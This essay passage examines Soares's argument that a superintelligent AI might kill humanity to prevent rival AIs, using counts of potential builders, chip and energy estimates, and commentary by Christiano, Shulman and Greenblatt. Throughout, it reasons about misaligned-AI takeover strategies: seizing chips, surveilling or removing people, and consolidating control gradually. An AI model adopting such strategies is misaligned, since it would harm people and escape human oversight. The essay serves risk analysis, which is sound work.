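| People who have led part of a frontier run | Yes, at a few hundred | From employers' records, but not reliably from public data | For a year or so |
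| Technical staff near the frontier | At present, but growing fast | From employers' records, except on secret projects | No, laboratories hire from other fields |
| Latent pool, given five years | Only at several million | No | No |
| Organizations near the frontier | Yes, at seven or eight | Yes, apart from secret projects | For about two years |
| Owners of enough chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Yes, by the supply of chips | The largest owners, but not renters | While chips are scarce |
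| Users of open-weight models | No | No | No |

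## What the counts mean for the rival-AI argument

Soares's argument holds only if the potential builders of a rival AI are humanity as a whole, or at least a group that an AI could not usefully separate from everyone else. The counts support this over only some periods. They can't show how an AI would respond to the threat, and several of Soares's critics think it would have little reason to kill anyone over it.

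### If few people can build a rival

If only a small group can build a rival AI, fear of rivals gives an AI no reason to act against anyone outside that group. The counts fit this premise well over the next year or two, since the leading developers have at most about 20,000 technical staff, or one person in 400,000 worldwide.

Poor information widens the group, but not enough to include everyone. A résumé classifier as inaccurate as the one Schons and colleagues built would pick out about 124,000 AI professionals, most of them wrongly, which is still fewer than one person in 60,000. Even the latent pool, given five years to learn, is about one person in 2,000. An AI that worried about rivals emerging over the next five years, and knew only people's education and jobs, would have no reason on these grounds to worry about the other 99.95 percent.

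The small group might grow if the AI acted against it. An attack could bring in new recruits, as with the ethnic groups that Cederman and colleagues studied, and an AI that could still lose power would have to weigh this against whatever it gained from attacking.

### If any technical society could do it in time

Soares's argument requires that the group able to build a rival AI include humanity as a whole. It does if any society with universities and factories could eventually build one, which seems likely over decades. A well-equipped team of newcomers could probably match today's best models within one to three years, and nothing in the field appears to take a lifetime to relearn. If a superintelligence appears in the next decade or so, the whole path from the first electronic computers will have taken less than a century, and a society that kept its libraries would start much further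 along that path.

People need a society and its equipment to build a rival AI. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, and doubts that "8 billion cavemen" could produce a superintelligence any time soon. The first computers came roughly 10,000 years after the first farms. People who had lost all their technology would therefore threaten only an AI that planned thousands of years ahead.

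A long horizon also weakens the argument, because the AI in power would keep improving. Another commenter argues that a superintelligence is much better than humanity at building the next superintelligence, so human projects working alone would soon fall too far behind to catch up. On this view, later human projects matter only if AI progress soon hits a ceiling that is high enough to allow superintelligence but low enough to keep the AI in power from pulling far ahead.

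Let A(t) be the capability of the AI in power t years after it takes over, and H(t) the capability of the best AI that humans could have built by then if nobody interfered. Let d be the largest gap at which a weaker AI could still cause serious trouble. Humans are a threat at time t if

H(t) ≥ A(t) − d

If A grows faster than H for good, humans may be a threat at first but eventually stop being one. Almost everyone would then become a potential builder at about the time when nothing they could build would matter. If capability has a ceiling M, A can never exceed it, and humans become a threat again once H reaches M − d. But d would probably be small by then, because the AI in power would have had years to collect hardware and a rival would need to be nearly its equal.

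### If chips are the real limit

If training a rival requires a great many advanced chips, an AI could remove the threat by controlling equipment and leave people alone. At the end of 2025, at most about 40 owners had enough chips for the largest training runs, and all depended on a few manufacturers.

Two commenters on Soares's post suggest versions of this. One thinks it would be easier for an AI to destroy human technological infrastructure than to kill everyone, but adds that the result might be just as bad for most people, who need global supply chains to survive. The other suggests a much narrower step, taking all the GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. This commenter thinks there are very few situations in which an AI would kill humanity only to prevent a second AI.

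The narrower version would do far less harm, because farms, hospitals and power stations worked without AI chips until recently. It might not require any extra effort from the AI either. An AI that wanted to think faster or run more copies of itself would take the chips whether or not it was worried about rivals.

Controlling the factories alone would take longer to have an effect. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so most of the chips already in human hands would fail within a decade. Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a rival needed. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold a year, one H100 could do the job after about 11 years, when few of today's chips would still work. If it fell sixfold a year, one H100 could do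 it in less than seven years, when some of them might still work.

Both figures probably underestimate how much hardware limits would hold developers back. People find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and nobody knows whether 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is anywhere near enough for a superintelligence.

Soares's footnote about monitoring also applies to chip factories, since clever people would try to build new ones without the AI noticing. But watching for these factories would be much easier than the pervasive monitoring that Soares compares with removing everyone. A chip factory is a huge building with unusual suppliers, and even Huawei will probably stay years behind Nvidia.

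### The cost of guarding against humans

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that a rival could be a threat in principle but thinks a very powerful AI could deal with it using almost no resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year.

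Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, replies to Soares's footnote. He argues that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, using a modest amount of energy even compared with the energy in people's food. The police would be copies of systems that the AI society already used everywhere else.

A rough calculation shows when this is plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* introduces an interview about a world in which AI does the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power that a human brain uses. Suppose each person had two guards of that kind. For 8 billion people they would use

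8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 20 W = 3.2 × 10¹¹ W

or 320 gigawatts. That is about a tenth of the world's present electricity supply, which is a serious expense. But it is only about two millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and less than a quadrillionth of the sun's total output. Christiano's trillionth therefore makes sense for an AI that can use energy on the scale of the solar system, but not for one that runs on today's power grid.

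An AI limited to today's chips would be much worse off. The table assumes two H100s per person and a world total of 20 million, the estimate for the end of 2025.

| People guarded | Number | H100s needed | Compared with the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff near the frontier | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| People who develop AI systems for a living | 1.5 million | 3 million | 15% |
| Latent pool, given five years | 4 million | 8 million | 40% |
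| Everyone | 8 billion | 16 billion | 800 times as many |

Two chips per person is arbitrary, and a single chip might well be enough for many people. But the ratios between the rows don't depend on that figure, and they show why the head count matters to a newly powerful AI. It could easily spare the chips to guard against a small profession but not against the whole human race. For an AI with the sun's energy, the difference between the rows would be negligible.

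Soares would presumably reply that guards can fail, since his footnote assumes that people would keep trying to get around them. This has some force over very long periods. Guards with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would have a 0.01 percent chance of failing in a century, but would probably fail at some point in a million years. But by then a human-built rival would be a million years late, and would matter only if AI capability had a ceiling.

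A better objection to Christiano and Shulman is that guarding against humans could take very few resources and still take more than removing them. An AI that placed no value on human survival would choose whichever option took less, however small both amounts were. Christiano seems to recognize this, because he says that even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh the resources at stake. His reply therefore moves the dispute from premise 5, about the resources required, to premise 1, about whether the AI is completely indifferent. Soares answers that his post is only about a completely indifferent AI.

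*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* depends on the same condition. It argues that an AI with a large enough advantage would lose little by keeping humanity alive, even counting any danger humans might pose later, but would do so only if it cared at least slightly about them. Training on human writing might make an AI care that much. The paper compares this to humans discovering a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which they would probably not want to let die out.

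### Weaker AIs and the timing of the motive

Christiano considers the rival-AI motive more plausible for weak AIs, which might struggle to be sure that humans were no threat without killing them. Ryan Greenblatt develops this idea in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AIs took over, he expects that about half of all living people would die, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

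Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from the AIs' industrial growth, not from rivals. He gives a 15 percent chance that this growth would wipe out humanity, for example by making the planet uninhabitable. He counts killings driven by fear of human resistance separately, as deaths from the takeover itself. Where industrial growth had not already caused extinction, he thinks the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, but everyone in only 5 percent of cases. Only part of that 5 percent could come from fear of a rival AI, since it also covers AIs that kill people simply to win. On these numbers, the motive Soares describes might help explain many deaths, but it adds little to the chance of extinction.

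A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks this is too low. The commenter argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against what people might do next, including building a competing AI. On this view, almost any misaligned AI in that position would gain from removing humanity, and only an AI far beyond human reach could safely leave people alone.

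Greenblatt replies that an AI could instead gain control gradually. Mass killing would make events less predictable and might provoke a stronger response, while the AI's position would improve with each month of peace. He also points out that coup leaders often try to avoid bloodshed. The commenter had already objected that an AI, unlike coup leaders, would not need people to rule over. This objection weakens the comparison with coups, but not Greenblatt's point about provoking a response, which depends only on people being able to fight back.

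The head count supports Greenblatt's argument on this point. If a newly powerful AI has only a few thousand skilled people to worry about for the next two years, attacking everyone would draw in billions of others who might have stayed out of the conflict.

### The people an AI would need

The AI Impacts essay raises a different obstacle. An AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, because AI systems run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and on chips that wear out. The supply chain for new chips is one of the most complicated ever created, and much of the knowledge behind it exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it from other engineers.

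An AI might learn to do all this work itself, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of succeeding without practice. Robots with good hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. Practising would also be risky, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than an AI lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade the necessary workers to help until it no longer needed them, but they live all over the world and would be hard to win over all at once.

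A reader commented that the essay overstates these problems without seriously considering how an AI could solve them. The reader agrees that the AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long. Five to seven years is a natural guess if the AI relies only on existing chips, and careful use of spares might extend that somewhat. So its need for people is a good reason for an AI not to kill them early, but it doesn't protect them permanently.

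While it lasts, this need conflicts with the motive to prevent rivals. The engineers who keep data centers running are some of the people best placed to help build another AI, so an AI that feared them would also depend on them. Those engineers in turn depend on farmers, doctors and teachers who could never build an AI, so the AI would need far more people than it had reason to fear.

### Other AIs as the rivals

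Another advanced AI would threaten a superintelligence as soon as it existed, whereas humans could do so only through something they had yet to build. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In a war between equals, being a few days faster could give one side a much larger share of the universe's resources, so each might take what it needed from humans even if it would rather leave them alone. Greenblatt also worries about several AIs in an industrial race they could not agree to slow down.

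In that kind of conflict, fear of a rival AI would lead to people being killed because they were in the way, whether or not they could have built an AI themselves. Counting skilled people therefore could not show who was at risk.

The number of rival AIs depends on how closely developers follow one another and how quickly the first AI pulls ahead. In his reply to Christiano, Soares doubts that fights over resources would last long, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. Another commenter on his post expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than six months, and puts the chance that several groups would still be competing at 80 percent at most.

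Counting developers can turn these guesses into rough numbers. Seven or eight developers are within about six months of the leader. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took six months, each of them might have a human-level AI by the time the first superintelligence appeared. If it took one month, perhaps only the top two or three would. These lags come from today's models and could grow once AI systems do most of the research, but they are a better guide to an AI's earliest rivals than the number of engineers in the world.

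The AI in power would also have to worry that the systems it built itself might not share its goals. One commenter thinks a superintelligence's main risk of a rival comes from these systems. Another replies that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. That's true, but an AI with limited attention would presumably deal with its most capable rivals first, and unaided humans would be among the least capable.

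Once AI systems can do research with little help, the ability to build a rival depends on who controls weights and hardware, and the latent pool loses most of its importance. Removing every engineer on Earth would not stop a capable AI already running in someone else's data center.

### Weak or strong, soon or later

These replies assume different AIs and different time limits. Here, a weak AI is one that has taken power but still needs people to run its hardware, and could lose power to a determined human effort. A strong AI can maintain and expand its own hardware, and can guard against humans using a negligible share of its resources.

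The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, avoiding oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down.

The weak stage could be short. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that Go programs went from losing to the worst human professionals to beating the best in one year. A commenter replied that AIs with roughly human abilities might exist for several years before far stronger ones, so the stronger AIs would appear in a world that already had the weaker ones. AI has so far progressed more slowly at research than it did at Go, since AI agents can do much of the engineering but are still weak at research judgment.

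| | Next year or two | Decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak AI** | Several thousand people and a few dozen compute owners could build a rival. The AI has a motive to watch or control them but needs many of them, and it has no such motive towards anyone else. | Potential builders grow to include any industrial society. The AI has a motive against humanity in general but cannot manage without it. |
| **Strong AI** | The same small group could build a rival, but taking the chips would stop them, so their exact number hardly matters. Other developers' AIs are the likelier rivals. | Almost everyone belongs to a society that could build an AI, but a late rival matters only if capability has a ceiling. The AI removes humans only if it places no value on them and finds this cheaper than guarding against them. |

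Soares's argument is most convincing for an AI on its way from weak to strong, which no longer needs people but can't yet guard against all of them without using a large share of its resources. That period could last for years. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take about seven years to reach the 16 billion needed to have two for every person. Such an AI would have some reason to fear people, but it could instead control the chips and the factories that make them, and Soares doesn't explain why it would prefer to remove the people.
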